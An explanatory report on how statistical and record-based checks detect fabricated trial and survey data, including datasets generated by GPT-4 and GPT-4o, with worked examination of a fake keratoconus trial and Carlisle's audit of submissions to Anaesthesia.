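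Missing or weak correlations also appear in the keratoconus trial and in the 2025 ophthalmology study. But GPT-4o could reproduce correlations when the prompt included them. *Generative adversarial networks vs large language models* listed the main correlations of three real datasets in its prompts, and the results matched them closely, with average similarity scores between 0.97 and 1.00 (where 1 is a perfect match).

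The shapes of the variables were less accurate. The study compared them using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the shares of real and generated values below any given point. For 150 rows of flower measurements, the average distance was about 0.16, roughly the smallest that a standard test would flag with 150 rows in each dataset. Two of the generated flowers had petals of negative width. In all six comparisons of measured variables, GPT-4o matched the shapes less well than a generator trained on the real rows. A prompt that describes a variable by its mean, standard deviation and range does not specify its shape.

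### Links that are too weak or too strong

Real hospital records have far more variables than a prompt usually describes. In *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation*, Lin, Yu and Lee (2025) asked o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, for 1,000 intensive-care records with 83 variables each. They prompted it in four ways, then trained a standard prediction program on the invented records to tell which patients died.

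The program's AUC was between 0.48 and 0.62 on real patients, where 0.5 again means guesswork, and between 0.43 and 0.51 on invented records from the same dataset. Even within the invented hospital, the program could not use the other variables to predict who died. In a real intensive-care unit, the sickest patients die more often, so an examiner could treat this result as a flag without another hospital's data.

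More careful prompts roughly halved the average difference between the invented and real distributions, but prediction got no better. Matching each column more closely evidently does little to improve the links between columns. Lin and colleagues found that o1 did better with small sets of variables. *Assessing Generative Models for Structured Data* (2025) reports that a language model given a few example rows failed to reproduce even simple relationships between pairs of variables.

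Newer models seem to make the opposite error when they answer surveys. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) compares correlations in answers from several models with those in real surveys from 35 countries. The models' correlations were stronger in 98.2% of 738 comparisons, though the comparisons overlap and so are not independent. The median correlation was a weak 0.13 in the real surveys, compared with 0.48 for Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic's model from July 2026) and 0.70 for Llama 3.3 (an older open model from Meta).

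A likely reason is that each answer a model writes becomes part of its input for later answers, so one invented opinion influences the next. A difference this large would be fairly easy to detect. If a pair of questions has a true correlation of 0.13 and a dataset of 100 people shows 0.48, the p-value is about 0.0001.

*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) described 14,000 real participants in a European survey to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, one at a time, and compared the models' answers to 15 attitude questions with the real ones. Fifteen unrelated answers would vary along 15 effective dimensions, and fifteen versions of a single opinion would vary along one. The real answers varied along nearly ten and the models' answers along about five, so the models' answers were too consistent with one another. They were also closer to the typical answer for each kind of person than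 real people's answers were, so they varied too little.

*Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) concludes that models preserve much of the structure of a real survey. This need not conflict with *Answering the persona, not the person*, because the 2026 study compared how characteristics rank as predictors of people's answers, and a model can get the ranking roughly right while making every link too strong. The ranking was also imperfect. Exposure to AI at work was the best predictor of whether people used AI in the real data, but it ranked fourth in Claude's answers.

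Together, these studies suggest that whether correlations are too weak or too strong could help distinguish numbers generated by a script from numbers a model writes directly. A simple script draws each column separately and leaves correlations near zero, while a model that writes the rows directly may make them too strong, as the Iranian faculty members often did. However, the evidence that models make correlations too strong comes from data on opinions, and blood pressures may behave differently. Weak correlations are also not a reliable sign of a script, since a model writing 83 variables directly could fail to maintain the links between them.

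### Which checks need genuine data

Some faults are visible without comparing the dataset to another. A BMI that does not match the patient's height and weight is wrong in any dataset, and so is a negative petal width. Medical knowledge is enough to reject a surgical ward with equal numbers of patients at every age from 18 to 89. GPT-4o's first dataset fails several such checks, but its second would pass most of them.

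The strength of a correlation is different, because the right answer depends on who the patients are. For height and weight, the genuine figures already mentioned are 0.43 for the Iranian students and about 0.55 for the patients in Seoul. In another trial that Desmet and colleagues examined, the average across 245 hospitals was only 0.26. Suppose that a script draws height and weight independently for 40 patients and an examiner tests their correlation against one of these figures. The chance of a flag at the 5% level is:

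| Correlation expected in genuine data | Chance of flagging independent draws |
|---|---|
| 0.26 | 36% |
| 0.43 | 80% |
| 0.55 | 96% |

An examiner who expects a correlation of 0.55 from a population whose true correlation is 0.26 will also flag many genuine datasets. The best comparison is usually data from other hospitals in the same trial, which used the same equipment and admission rules. For a study at a single hospital, the examiner has to find data on similar patients elsewhere.

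*Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* recommends comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic, and its results support this. When the researchers compared invented Stroop datasets with genuine ones, a check for natural variation in the standard deviations separated the two perfectly. If they had relied on theory alone, the same check would have flagged all 21 genuine laboratories.

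Having genuine data does not help much if the comparison is too crude. *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data* compared fake tumour samples with real ones using principal component analysis, which condenses thousands of measurements into a few combined ones for plotting. On the graph, the samples made from random numbers were far from the real ones. Those made by resampling were among the real ones, so an examiner who relied on the graph would have accepted them, even though resampling mixes genes from different patients.

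Correlation checks are also limited, whatever the comparison dataset, because they can find only links that the generated data failed to reproduce. A dataset modelled closely on real patients may reproduce the ones the examiner thinks to check. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which ranks models by how well they imitate people on psychological questionnaires, illustrates the problem. On its main score, a simple program that draws all the answers jointly from a multivariate normal distribution got 0.949, higher than both 100 real respondents (0.886) and Claude Opus 4.7 (0.789).

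Comparing separate datasets from the same source may still reveal signs of fabrication. GPT-4o produced two files of fish measurements in separate sessions, with its memory of earlier chats switched off, and many of the rows were the same in both. Two independent catches of real fish, measured to several decimal places, should share hardly any rows. The researchers could not explain the overlap in GPT-4o's files, but it could have come from scripts that started from the same random seed.

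## A worked examination of one fabricated trial dataset

Two separate examinations of the fabricated keratoconus trial of 2023 are public, so a reader can see how checks on individual participant data work on a complete dataset. Three Italian researchers, Andrea Taloni, Vincenzo Scorcia and Giuseppe Giannaccare, described the dataset in a letter to *JAMA Ophthalmology* that November to show how easily a language model could supply evidence for a false conclusion. They used GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, with Advanced Data Analysis, which let it write and run Python code. Newer models may not make the same mistakes.

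### The false result

In keratoconus, the cornea (the clear front of the eye) thins and bulges, which distorts vision. In severe cases, a surgeon can replace the full thickness of the cornea with donor tissue, an operation called penetrating keratoplasty (PK). In deep anterior lamellar keratoplasty (DALK), the surgeon replaces the outer layers and keeps the patient's innermost layer.

The team asked GPT-4 for data on 300 eyes belonging to 250 patients, according to Awesome Capital's *ChatGPT Created a Fake Dataset With Skewed Results* (2023), a repost of an article from MedPage Today. They wanted each patient's sex and date of birth, the date and type of surgery, eye measurements and any complications. They gave ranges and means for the measurements and required better results after DALK. The two main measures were best spectacle-corrected visual acuity (the sharpest vision a patient has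 with glasses) and topographic cylinder (the amount of astigmatism on a map of the cornea). The dataset favoured DALK on both, with p-values below 0.001.

Real studies do not support either difference. *Penetrating Keratoplasty versus Deep Anterior Lamellar Keratoplasty for Keratoconus* (Shams, Sharifi and colleagues, 2022) pooled 18 studies of acuity with 4,689 eyes and found practically no difference between the operations (p = 0.87). For topographic cylinder, it pooled 14 studies with 1,136 eyes and obtained a p-value of 0.36. DALK did lead to fewer graft rejections, fewer cataracts and fewer cases of high pressure in the eye, so a claim that it was safer would have had some real evidence behind it. Only two of the review's 30 studies were randomised trials. One of them, from 2010, compared 35 PK and 42 DALK operations and found similar results for up to two years.

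Two of the dataset's makers described the prompting differently. Giannaccare said the prompts were "very complex", with a large set of rules. Taloni told Hanson, in *AI’s data fakery is ‘scary’, but the problem is already huge*, that the prompt was simple and that a real fabricator would keep prompting until the mistakes were gone. Both may have meant a long list of rules with little correction afterwards, in which case the examiners had something close to a first draft.

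### Eight flaws

*Nature* asked Jack Wilkinson, a biostatistician at the University of Manchester, and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the data. Pesquisa FAPESP's *Study shows potential for ChatGPT to fabricate and defraud clinical trial results* (2024) lists three problems that they found. Matthias Wjst, who writes the blog Science Surf, obtained the file from the Italian team and ran what he called a "quick & dirty" script on it. He listed seven flaws in Science Surf's *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* (2023). Some of the findings overlap, and together they come to about eight:

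| Flaw | Who reported it | What found it | Weight as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names that do not fit the recorded sex | Both | Record logic | Strong if common |
| Operations at weekends | Wjst | Calendar | Strong if common |
| Only five levels of acuity | Wjst | Knowledge of clinics | Moderate |
| Odd ages (too many ending in 7 or 8; many 17-year-olds) | Wilkinson and Lu; Wjst | Statistics | Moderate |
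| No missing values | Wjst | Knowledge of clinics | Weak |
| Uneven second and third digits | Wjst | Statistics | Weak |
| No correlation before and after surgery | Wilkinson and Lu | Statistics | Disputed |
| Repeated patient identifiers | Wjst | Record logic | None without further detail |

The two flaws that need the least statistics are the hardest to explain away.

### Names and identifiers

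If a script draws names and sexes separately, about half the rows will contain a mismatch, or around 150 in a dataset of 300. The script that could label a Nissan as a BMW had the same fault. Genuine records also contain some mismatches, because clerks make mistakes and some names are ambiguous (Andrea is usually a man's name in Italy and a woman's in Germany), but these would affect only a few rows in 300. A count of the mismatches would have made the finding much easier to weigh, but neither Pesquisa FAPESP nor Wjst gives one.

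Outsiders can rarely run this check, because researchers normally remove patients' names before sharing trial data. A journal or a rival team would have only code numbers. A hospital or regulator with access to the original records could still run the check.

The prompt itself required the repeated identifiers, because 300 eyes from 250 people means that 50 patients must appear twice. Wjst calls the "double eyes" nonsense but does not say in words what is wrong with them. The two rows for a patient should still have the same name, sex and date of birth, and one should describe the left eye and the other the right. If they don't, that would be good evidence that something was wrong with the file.

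Pesquisa FAPESP also reports 160 men and 140 women, a total of 300 participants. That total matches the number of eyes in the dataset, so somebody may have counted rows rather than patients. An examiner should resolve this discrepancy first, since most of the tests depend on the sample size.

### Weekend operations

A corneal transplant for keratoconus is usually planned surgery, which most hospitals do on weekdays. A script that picks dates at random will put about two sevenths of the operations at weekends, or about 86 out of 300. Unlike a digit test, checking for weekend operations works on very small samples, because ten random dates have a 97% chance of including at least one Saturday or Sunday.

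There are innocent reasons for a few such dates. Donor corneas keep for only a limited time, so a hospital may sometimes operate on a Saturday. Swapping the day and the month when entering a date can also turn a weekday into a weekend date. The examiner also has to know where the trial took place, since several of the studies in the review by Shams and colleagues came from Egypt and Saudi Arabia, where the weekend is now Friday and Saturday. The proportion of weekend dates therefore matters more than their presence, and a proportion near two sevenths would be difficult to explain in any planned surgical trial. Wjst does not report the proportion in his text.

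He adds that surgery dates should be spread fairly evenly over the study period. Uneven dates are weaker evidence of fabrication, because holidays, staff shortages and an irregular supply of donor corneas can leave gaps in a genuine schedule.

People who invent patients also make mistakes with dates. *Can AI learn to fake a clinical trial?* (Igiogbe, 2026) describes a large stroke trial that ran from 1989 to 1995. A neurologist in the Dutch town of Almelo reported 438 participants, at least 349 of whom had never taken part. Some of their follow-up assessments were dated on weekends, which the trial's rules prohibited. Weekend dates are therefore a possible sign of invention, but they don't suggest that a language model was involved.

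### A file without gaps

Wjst puts the absence of missing values first on his list and says that it is impossible in real life. A simple calculation supports him if the file is supposed to be raw. If each of a trial's 3,000 entries independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being missing, the chance of a complete table would be about 5%. At one in a hundred, it would be practically zero.

But cleaning can remove gaps in the data, so an examiner should first ask which version of the file the researchers released. If they say it is exactly what the clinic recorded, a file with no gaps is quite suspicious.

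### The seventeen-year-olds

The surplus of ages ending in 7 or 8 looks like the digit preference of a person, or of a model writing numbers directly. Such a preference would be odd if GPT-4 drew the ages with its code tool, but it may have written some of them itself. Alternatively, the surplus reported by Wilkinson and Lu and the many 17-year-olds reported by Wjst may be the same flaw.

Suppose that the youngest patients in a trial are 17, and that each year of age has 10% fewer patients than the one before. The mean age is 26, which is believable for this operation. Each run of ten ages starts with one ending in 7 and finishes with one ending in 6, so 7 is the most common final digit and 6 the least common. Among 300 patients, about 46 will have an age ending in 7, 41 an age ending in 8, and only 18 an age ending in 6. The chi-square statistic for the final digits is about 27, well above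 the threshold of 16.92, even though the uneven digits come from the age distribution and not from anyone choosing them.

This is only an illustration, but it is easy to test. If the surplus disappears when the examiner leaves out the patients aged 17 and 18, the problem is an abrupt start to the age range. If ages 27, 28, 37 and 38 are also too common, a preference for ages ending in 7 or 8 is more likely. The examiner should count each patient once, because 50 repeated patients would raise the chi-square statistic by about a third on average.

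The large group of patients aged exactly 17 is odd, and a script can produce such a group by moving out-of-range values to the nearest limit. The age itself is plausible, since *Quality of Vision after Deep Anterior Lamellar Keratoplasty*, which compares 36 real patients after the two operations, includes people as young as 14. A real trial might have a smaller cluster at 17 if it admitted patients from that age and many of them had been waiting for surgery.

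### Five levels of vision

Acuity is usually recorded as a line on a chart, so only a limited number of values can occur. Five values still seem too few for 300 eyes. In the comparison of 36 real patients, acuities after surgery ran from 0 to 0.7 in one group and from 0 to 1 in the other, on a scale where 0 is normal vision and higher numbers are worse. In steps of 0.1, those ranges allow eight and eleven values. A narrow range in the prompt, combined with rounding, could explain the five levels in the fabricated file. The innocent explanation would be that the clinic used a very coarse chart.

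Wjst was satisfied with most of the distributions, which had "quite nice Gaussian shapes" (bell curves) apart from the ages. For acuity, however, a bell curve may be a sign of fabrication. In the PK group of the real patients, the mean and standard deviation were both 0.18 and the lowest value was 0. A bell curve with that mean and spread would put about 16% of the eyes below 0, but none were. Real results after a transplant tend to cluster near normal vision, with a tail of eyes that did badly. If acuity was among the bell-shaped variables in the fabricated file, Wjst missed a better clue than some of those on his list.

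The last flaw he lists, the uneven second and third digits, is weak evidence of fabrication. He ran a chi-square test on two variables and noted that Benford's law did not apply, so he needed another reason to expect evenly spread digits. Eye measurements often give no such reason. Opticians prescribe lenses in steps of a quarter of a dioptre, for example, so two-decimal prescriptions end in 00, 25, 50 or 75. An acuity with five levels, the sixth flaw, cannot have evenly spread digits either. If acuity was one of the two variables he tested, its few levels would have caused the uneven digits.

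### Vision before and after surgery

The examiners disagree about only one of the flaws. Wilkinson and Lu treated the lack of correlation between eye tests before and after surgery as a flaw in the dataset. Wjst remarked in an aside that he did not expect a high correlation between acuity before and after the operation, and linked to a medical study.

Vision before surgery is probably weakly correlated with vision afterward, which fits what Wjst wrote, so a complete absence of correlation would be slightly odd. The surgeon removes the damaged tissue that caused most of the poor vision, so a very bad eye may do as well as a moderately bad one. But the operation does not treat the retina or the optic nerve, so an eye with a second problem there will have poor vision both before and after.

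With 300 eyes, a correlation further than about 0.11 from zero is significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation in such patients is 0.2, a genuine dataset would show a significant correlation about 94% of the time. If it is 0.1, that falls to 41%, and most genuine datasets would show no significant correlation, like the fabricated one. These figures treat the eyes as independent, which is not quite right for two eyes of one patient. The file is therefore large enough to settle the question once the true correlation is known, and the before-and-after measurements from any sizeable real trial would give an estimate of it.

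Wjst also examined the other correlations and found them suspect, but saw no major flaw. For example, he wondered why astigmatism seemed to depend on whether the eye was the left or the right. A strong link of that kind would be hard to explain medically, but a weak one could easily arise by chance among so many pairs of variables, so he was sensible to leave it off his list.

### Examiners who knew the answer

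Wilkinson, Lu and Wjst all knew the data were fake before they started. An examiner who knows this has reason to keep looking until they find something, and to count ambiguous features as flaws. Wjst treated the repeated identifiers this way. The objection applies less to Wilkinson and Lu because, according to Hanson, they used techniques that are common in screening for authenticity.

As far as published accounts show, none of the three ran the same checks on a genuine dataset, so the exercise provides no false-positive rate. Wjst himself wrote that a true clinical dataset would have been very helpful for comparison. Someone who believes a dataset is fabricated could easily find flaws in it even if it is genuine, as the stroke trial illustrates. When researchers reanalysed its data with monitoring software in 2021, the fraudulent centre in Almelo was the second most unusual of 60. Igiogbe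 reports that the most unusual centre was genuine and had recruited exceptionally old patients with complicated illnesses.

This problem affects the mismatched names and the weekend operations least. Both should be rare in any real trial of planned surgery, so an examiner with no prior suspicion would probably have asked about them. Those questions would have settled the matter quickly because, as Wjst points out, the trial had no public registry entry, no written procedures and no data backup. In the stroke trial, too, the decisive evidence came from outside the tables, when a laboratory found that the centre's blood samples were a mixture from a few people.

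The examination also covered only one file. Wilkinson told Hanson that he had asked people to make other datasets with GPT, and that every one he had checked so far was "pretty poor". That suggests the keratoconus data were not unusually bad for 2023, although he gave no numbers and again knew what he was looking at. He was not very worried that fabricated datasets would improve, because he thought most fabricators had little skill and would not know what to ask a model for. Taloni expected fabricators to correct each error as they found it. *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets* (Taloni, Coco and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger set of fabricated data that Wjst and Taloni later worked on together.

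## Running many tests together and judging the result

The examiners of the keratoconus trial had a single file and chose their checks as they went along. An editor who wants to screen every submission needs a fixed list of checks, but a long list will turn up something odd in most genuine datasets too. How strongly a flag suggests fabrication therefore depends on how often the same checks flag honest data and on how common fabrication is.

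### Twelve datasets from GPT-4o

Taloni, Coco and colleagues, a team of nine that included Wjst, thought up three clinical studies, each comparing two treatments for an eye disease, and in November 2024 they had GPT-4o produce 12 datasets. They then examined the patients' details, last digits, correlations, distributions and outliers, and read the records for anything clinically unrealistic. Of 304 tests, 103 raised a flag (33.9%). The abstract gives the type of 62 of these:

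| Flag | Count |
|---|---|
| Names that do not fit the recorded sex | 12 |
| First visits at weekends | 12 |
| Very weak correlations (r below 0.1) | 12 |
| Errors in calculating age | 9 |
| Repetitive patterns in last digits | 7 |
| Suspicious distribution shape | 6 |
| Lack of uniformity | 4 |

These numbers are probably counts of datasets, though the abstract does not specify this. They are very unlikely to be counts of patients, because a script that draws names and sexes separately would produce far more than 12 mismatches. No count is higher than 12, and three are exactly 12, as one would expect if each check ran once per dataset and every dataset failed those three. This reading is less certain for last digits, because an examiner can test several columns in one file, so the seven flags might come from three or four files.

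An age error presumably means that a patient's age disagrees with the dates of birth and visit. Subtracting the year of birth from the year of the visit gives the wrong age in about half the rows, because about half the patients have not yet had their birthday that year. Someone in a real clinic could make the same mistake in a spreadsheet, so the error is a reason to ask about the data but only weak evidence of fabrication.

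Mismatched names and weekend dates had also been the strongest clues in the 2023 file. Twelve failures out of 12 would be compatible with a true failure rate as low as 78% even if the files were independent, and these all came from one model and described only three studies. When the team made 12 more datasets with the checks in mind, only 14 of 304 tests (4.6%) raised a flag, and four of the datasets passed as authentic.

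### Flags that chance would raise

If all 304 tests used the usual 5% threshold, they would raise about 15 flags on average on genuine data (304 × 0.05), and usually between 8 and 23 if the tests were independent. They are not quite independent, because tests on the same file share its rows, and one block of copied patients can trigger several at once. This dependence leaves the average at 15 but makes very low and very high totals more common. It is very unlikely to explain the 103 flags across the twelve files.

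However, many of the tests, such as those checking names against recorded sex, weekend visits and ages, did not use a 5% threshold. The limit for a weak correlation is also fixed, so how often it flags genuine data depends on the variables. In a file of 100 patients, two measurements with a true correlation of 0.3 will show a correlation below 0.1 only about 2% of the time, while two unrelated measurements will show one between −0.1 and 0.1 about two-thirds of the time.

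If these four checks ran once per dataset, they account for 48 of the 304 tests. That leaves at most 256 tests with a 5% threshold, of which about 13 would be flagged by chance. The abstract does not give the real number.

It doesn't mention a genuine dataset either, which is the larger gap. Running the same tests on a dozen real eye studies would have shown how often real clinics record a Saturday visit or get an age wrong. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether a flag rate of 33.9% is seven times the normal rate or only twice.

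The lack of controls matters even more for the second batch. Its 14 flags are slightly fewer than the 15 expected by chance in genuine data at a 5% threshold. A flag or two is also normal for a genuine file. The study ran about 25 tests per dataset, and with 25 independent tests at the 5% level, a genuine file has a 72% chance of at least one flag, so only three or four in twelve would have none. Four of the second batch passed, although the abstract does not define a pass, and the team found suspicious shapes or other problems in the rest.

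The standard way to adjust for running many tests is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 25 tests, each one needs a p-value below 0.002, and a genuine file then has at most a 5% chance of being flagged by any test. The correction also lowers power. In the earlier example of 300 ages, where 15% of the values end in 7 and another 15% end in 8, the last-digit test detects the pattern about nine times in ten at a threshold of 0.05 but only about half the time at 0.002. Running fewer tests reduces this loss of power, which is a good reason to leave out tests that don't suit the data, such as Benford's law for ages.

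### Researchers who fabricated on request

Some experiments on human fabricators have the controls that the GPT-4o study seems to lack. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, the source of the Stroop comparison, also had an earlier part that used only summary statistics from anchoring experiments. Anchoring is the tendency of people who have just seen a high number to give higher estimates. The genuine data came from 36 laboratories that had all run the same four experiments, which asked people to estimate quantities such as the distance from San Francisco to New York.

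Another 39 psychology researchers invented means and standard deviations for the same four experiments, with 25 people in each group. They had to show an effect of the anchor and no difference between men and women. A spreadsheet recalculated the significance tests as they typed and displayed a tick when the numbers gave the required result. They knew the team would look for signs of fabrication, but not how, and the three whose data were hardest to detect could win an extra $50.

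The team then ran its checks on all 75 sets of results, with a threshold of 1%:

| Check | Invented sets flagged (of 39) | Genuine sets flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Men and women too alike | 12 | 6 |
| Anchor effect too similar in men and women | 11 | 8 |
| Standard deviations too alike, assuming one common spread | 39 | 36 |
| Standard deviations too alike, allowing for different spreads | 9 | 0 |
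| Planned combination of tests | 19 | 16 |

The first two checks look for too many high p-values, much as Carlisle's baseline method does, and overall they separated invented from genuine results no better than chance. The team had expected them to work, since the same idea had helped expose Fujii. They may have failed because the spreadsheet showed the fabricators their p-values, which perhaps kept them from making the groups too alike. Someone who invents a baseline table usually doesn't see the p-values while doing so.

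The third check flagged every genuine laboratory because it was built on the false assumption that guesses about miles, inhabitants and births have the same spread after standardisation. Allowing for different spreads removed all the false alarms, but the check then found only 23% of the invented sets. The researchers added this version after seeing that the planned one did not work, so it might do worse on new data.

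The size of the invented effects revealed fabrication more often. On a scale where 1 is the maximum, the median anchoring effect was 0.89 in the invented results and 0.66 in the genuine ones. In each of the four experiments, more than half of the fabricators reported a larger effect than any of the 36 laboratories had found. The difference was even clearer in the Stroop data, where only three of the 28 invented effects fell within the genuine range.

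This could be useful against language models, because a person who asks a model for a false result usually wants a convincing one. The features listed in the abstract of the GPT-4o study do not include the size of the treatment effect. But in the anchoring study, the 11 fabricators who used random-number generators exaggerated less and were harder to catch, although the Stroop study found no such difference. The comparison also needs an unselected set of genuine effects. Journals prefer striking results, so the published literature overstates many effects, and an exaggerated fake effect may look ordinary by comparison.

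Combining the tests did not make up for the weak ones. The planned combination flagged nearly as large a share of the genuine sets as of the invented ones. In the Stroop study, a combination of ten tests ranked the datasets very well (AUC 0.96), but the check on standard deviations did better alone. At an ordinary threshold, both the combination and that check would have flagged every genuine laboratory. *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?* (Crone, 2025) describes the existing research on such tools as largely inconsistent, which fits the results of these two studies.

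These results do not show whether GPT-4o is worse than psychologists at fabricating data, because the psychologists were trying to escape detection and did not have to invent names, birthdays or appointments. All twelve of the model's first datasets seem to have failed on those details.

### A journal that asked for the raw data

Controlled experiments leave open how often fabricated data reach a journal. The best-known attempt to find out began in 2017, when Carlisle, an editor of *Anaesthesia* as well as the inventor of the baseline method, started to examine every randomised trial that the journal received. Carlisle (2020), in *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, reports on 526 trials up to March 2020. For 153 of them he had the individual participant data:

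| Material | Trials | False data | "Zombie" trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| With individual participant data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Summary statistics only | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

Carlisle's definition of false data includes impossible values, incorrect calculations, material copied from published papers, and duplicated blocks of rows. He calls a trial a zombie if it has so much false data that he thinks a journal would have retracted it had someone found the flaws after publication. The category covers authors who were incompetent as well as those who lied, and he calls it a record of his own opinion, so Mo and colleagues go too far when they report the 26% as trials with fabricated data.

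Selection partly explains the gap between 44% and 2%. Until early 2019, Carlisle asked for spreadsheets only when he was suspicious, and half of the 16 he examined contained false data. After that, the journal routinely requested them from the countries that submitted the most manuscripts, including China, South Korea, India, Japan and Egypt. About 43% of the 137 spreadsheets from this later period contained false data, so selection by suspicion cannot explain most of the difference. Selection by country might explain some of it, and Carlisle wonders whether he looked harder at trials from China and Egypt.

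The published figures also allow a rough check of the baseline method. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had baseline tables with a combined p-value above 0.01, so a screen at that threshold would have caught only 12. It would also have flagged 13 trials in which he identified no false data, though some of those may have contained false data too, because he did not have every spreadsheet.

His methods were often simple. He coloured repeated values in Excel, plotted columns in the order the authors had supplied, and sorted rows by age, height and weight. In one trial that the journal had already published, he worked for more than 24 hours on a file of 536 rows and 91 columns before sorting exposed copied segments. In another file, he missed repeated sequences in one group until the paper's fourth revision. The authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made up the data. Three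 submissions from the same authors shared some patients, with details such as age or weight altered, which he noticed only when he opened the files together.

A few trials failed without a spreadsheet. One reported 32 proportions, such as 26 out of 100 and 66 out of 100, and every count was even. If even and odd counts were equally likely and the counts were independent, the probability of all 32 being even would be about one in four billion.

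The audit ended more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it provides no direct evidence about data from language models. Many of the faults that Carlisle describes involve copying, which people do when they need thousands of values and tire of inventing them (the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells). A language model that uses a random-number routine can produce that many values without copying. Individual participant data would still help expose trials fabricated by a model, but the gain might be smaller than the twentyfold difference Carlisle reports, and it would come more from names, dates and missing links than from duplicates.

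### From a flag to a probability

An editor with a flagged trial wants to know how likely it is that somebody made up the data. The p-value cannot answer this. The answer depends on three quantities: the prevalence p, or the share of trials that are fabricated; the sensitivity s, or the share of fabricated trials that the test flags; and the false-positive rate f. The probability that a flagged trial is fabricated is:

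(p × s) / [p × s + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose that a journal receives 1,000 trials, of which 2% are fabricated, and that a test flags 80% of fabricated trials and 5% of genuine ones. It will flag 16 of the 20 fabricated trials. It will also flag 49 of the 980 genuine ones, because there are so many more of them. Of the 65 flagged trials, 16 are fabricated, or about one in four. With the same sensitivity, other values of p and f give:

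| Share of trials fabricated | f = 72% | f = 5% | f = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 25% | 62% |
| 10% | 11% | 64% | 90% |
| 25% | 27% | 84% | 96% |

The column for 72% shows what happens if an examiner runs 25 tests at the 5% level and treats any flag as a reason for suspicion. The probability that the data are fabricated is then about the same after a flag as before it.

*Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* includes a similar calculation, with 2% prevalence, a 5% false-positive rate and a test that catches every fabricated dataset. Under these assumptions, 29% of the datasets flagged by the test would be fabricated. The researchers conclude that about one in three detections would be false, but the correct figure is about seven in ten.

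The 2% is the share of scientists who admitted in surveys to fabricating or falsifying data at least once, so it is not a share of trials. The trials Carlisle called zombies made up 8% of all submissions and 26% of those with spreadsheets, though some of them may have been ruined by honest mistakes. Nobody knows what share of current submissions contain numbers from a language model. An editor can still use the formula by trying several values for that share, and should distrust any conclusion that holds only for the highest.

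The false-positive rate causes as much trouble. In the anchoring study, the best check on standard deviations flagged none of the 36 genuine laboratories, but a check with a true false-positive rate of 8% would produce the same result about one time in twenty. With a sensitivity of 23% and a prevalence of 2%, a flagged dataset is certain to be fabricated if the false-positive rate is zero, but has about a 6% chance of being fabricated if the rate is 8%. It would take around 300 genuine datasets with no flags to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%. None of the studies of model-made data discussed here includes a comparison of that size.

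A second flag helps a lot if it is independent of the first. In the example with 1,000 trials, a flag from another test with the same sensitivity and false-positive rate would raise the probability from 25% to 84%. But flags often share a cause, such as copied rows or a wrong sample size, and an examiner should count these as one.

By the same arithmetic, passing the check with 23% sensitivity lowers the probability of fabrication from 2% to about 1.5%, assuming the check never flags genuine data. The sensitivity may be even lower for data fabricated with the checks in mind.

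### The order of work

Before anyone opens the file, the examiner writes down which tests suit the variables, what result will count as a flag, and how many flags will lead to a question. This should include thresholds for checks that have no p-value, since flagging "any weekend visit" is very different from flagging "more than a tenth of visits at weekends". *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* recommends that a researcher who does not know the earlier results carry out the closer inspection. A simple way to arrange this is to give that researcher the suspect file mixed with genuine ones.

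The next step is to obtain the individual participant data as the clinic recorded them. Carlisle asked for a column for every variable in the paper. Timing matters because an editor can refuse to publish without the data, while a reader of the published paper can only ask for them. Bramley (2024), in *Risk of bias and problematic trials*, notes that finding problematic trials frequently depends on individual participant data, which are often unavailable after publication. The problematic trials had fewer authors and a single centre, but did not otherwise differ reliably from the others.

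Asking all authors for their data is better than asking only those who look suspicious or work in certain countries. A rule based on countries guarantees that most detections will come from those countries. Asking everyone also supplies genuine files for comparison, which helps most with trials at a single hospital.

An editor should also ask which authors have seen the data. In 2020, journals retracted two COVID-19 papers because only one author had access to the patient records, which the company Surgisphere called confidential. Science Surf's *Fighting AI with AI* presents the work on GPT-4o's datasets as a way to recognise this type of fraud.

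In 2019, a fabricator who received Carlisle's request for a spreadsheet had to fill in thousands of cells. GPT-4o could later produce a table of 6,166 surgical patients from a written description, so a complete file that arrives within a day of the request is now little evidence that the patients exist.

If flags remain after a comparison with genuine data, the authors should have a chance to explain them. The questions should be specific and neutral, such as why 80 of these visits fall on a Sunday or how the team calculated age. Many answers will be innocent, as researchers showed when they checked the data behind impossible means in their papers. But *Anaesthesia* published two of the trials with false data after their authors had corrected what looked like minor, unintentional errors. Sometimes the answer confirms fabrication, as with the medical student.

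Invented data can pass every test in this report. A fabricator can also answer questions about the data, and may use a language model to do it, so the decisive evidence has to come from someone else. A public registry can show whether the team registered the trial before recruiting the first patient, and whether the sample size and outcomes match the paper. An ethics committee can confirm whether it approved the trial. The hospital should have appointment lists, laboratory results and signed consent forms for patients who really took part.

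Getting this evidence is slow. Carlisle describes spending many fruitless hours trying to reach ethics committees and regulators, and when he wrote his report, the journal had waited more than a year for one institution to finish an investigation. Meanwhile, authors can submit a rejected trial to another journal. About a third of the trials in which he had found false data later appeared in print, including 15 zombie trials.

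People who write systematic reviews, which pool all the trials on a question, work with published papers and seldom have the raw data. *INSPECT-SR*, by Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues including Wjst, Brown and Heathers (2025), presents a tool for them. According to Cochrane's *New tool detects problematic trials before they distort evidence*, it guides reviewers through 21 checks in four areas: notices issued after publication, the conduct and governance of the study, its text and figures, and its results. Only the last area is mainly about numbers, so most of the tool depends on evidence that an invented spreadsheet cannot supply.

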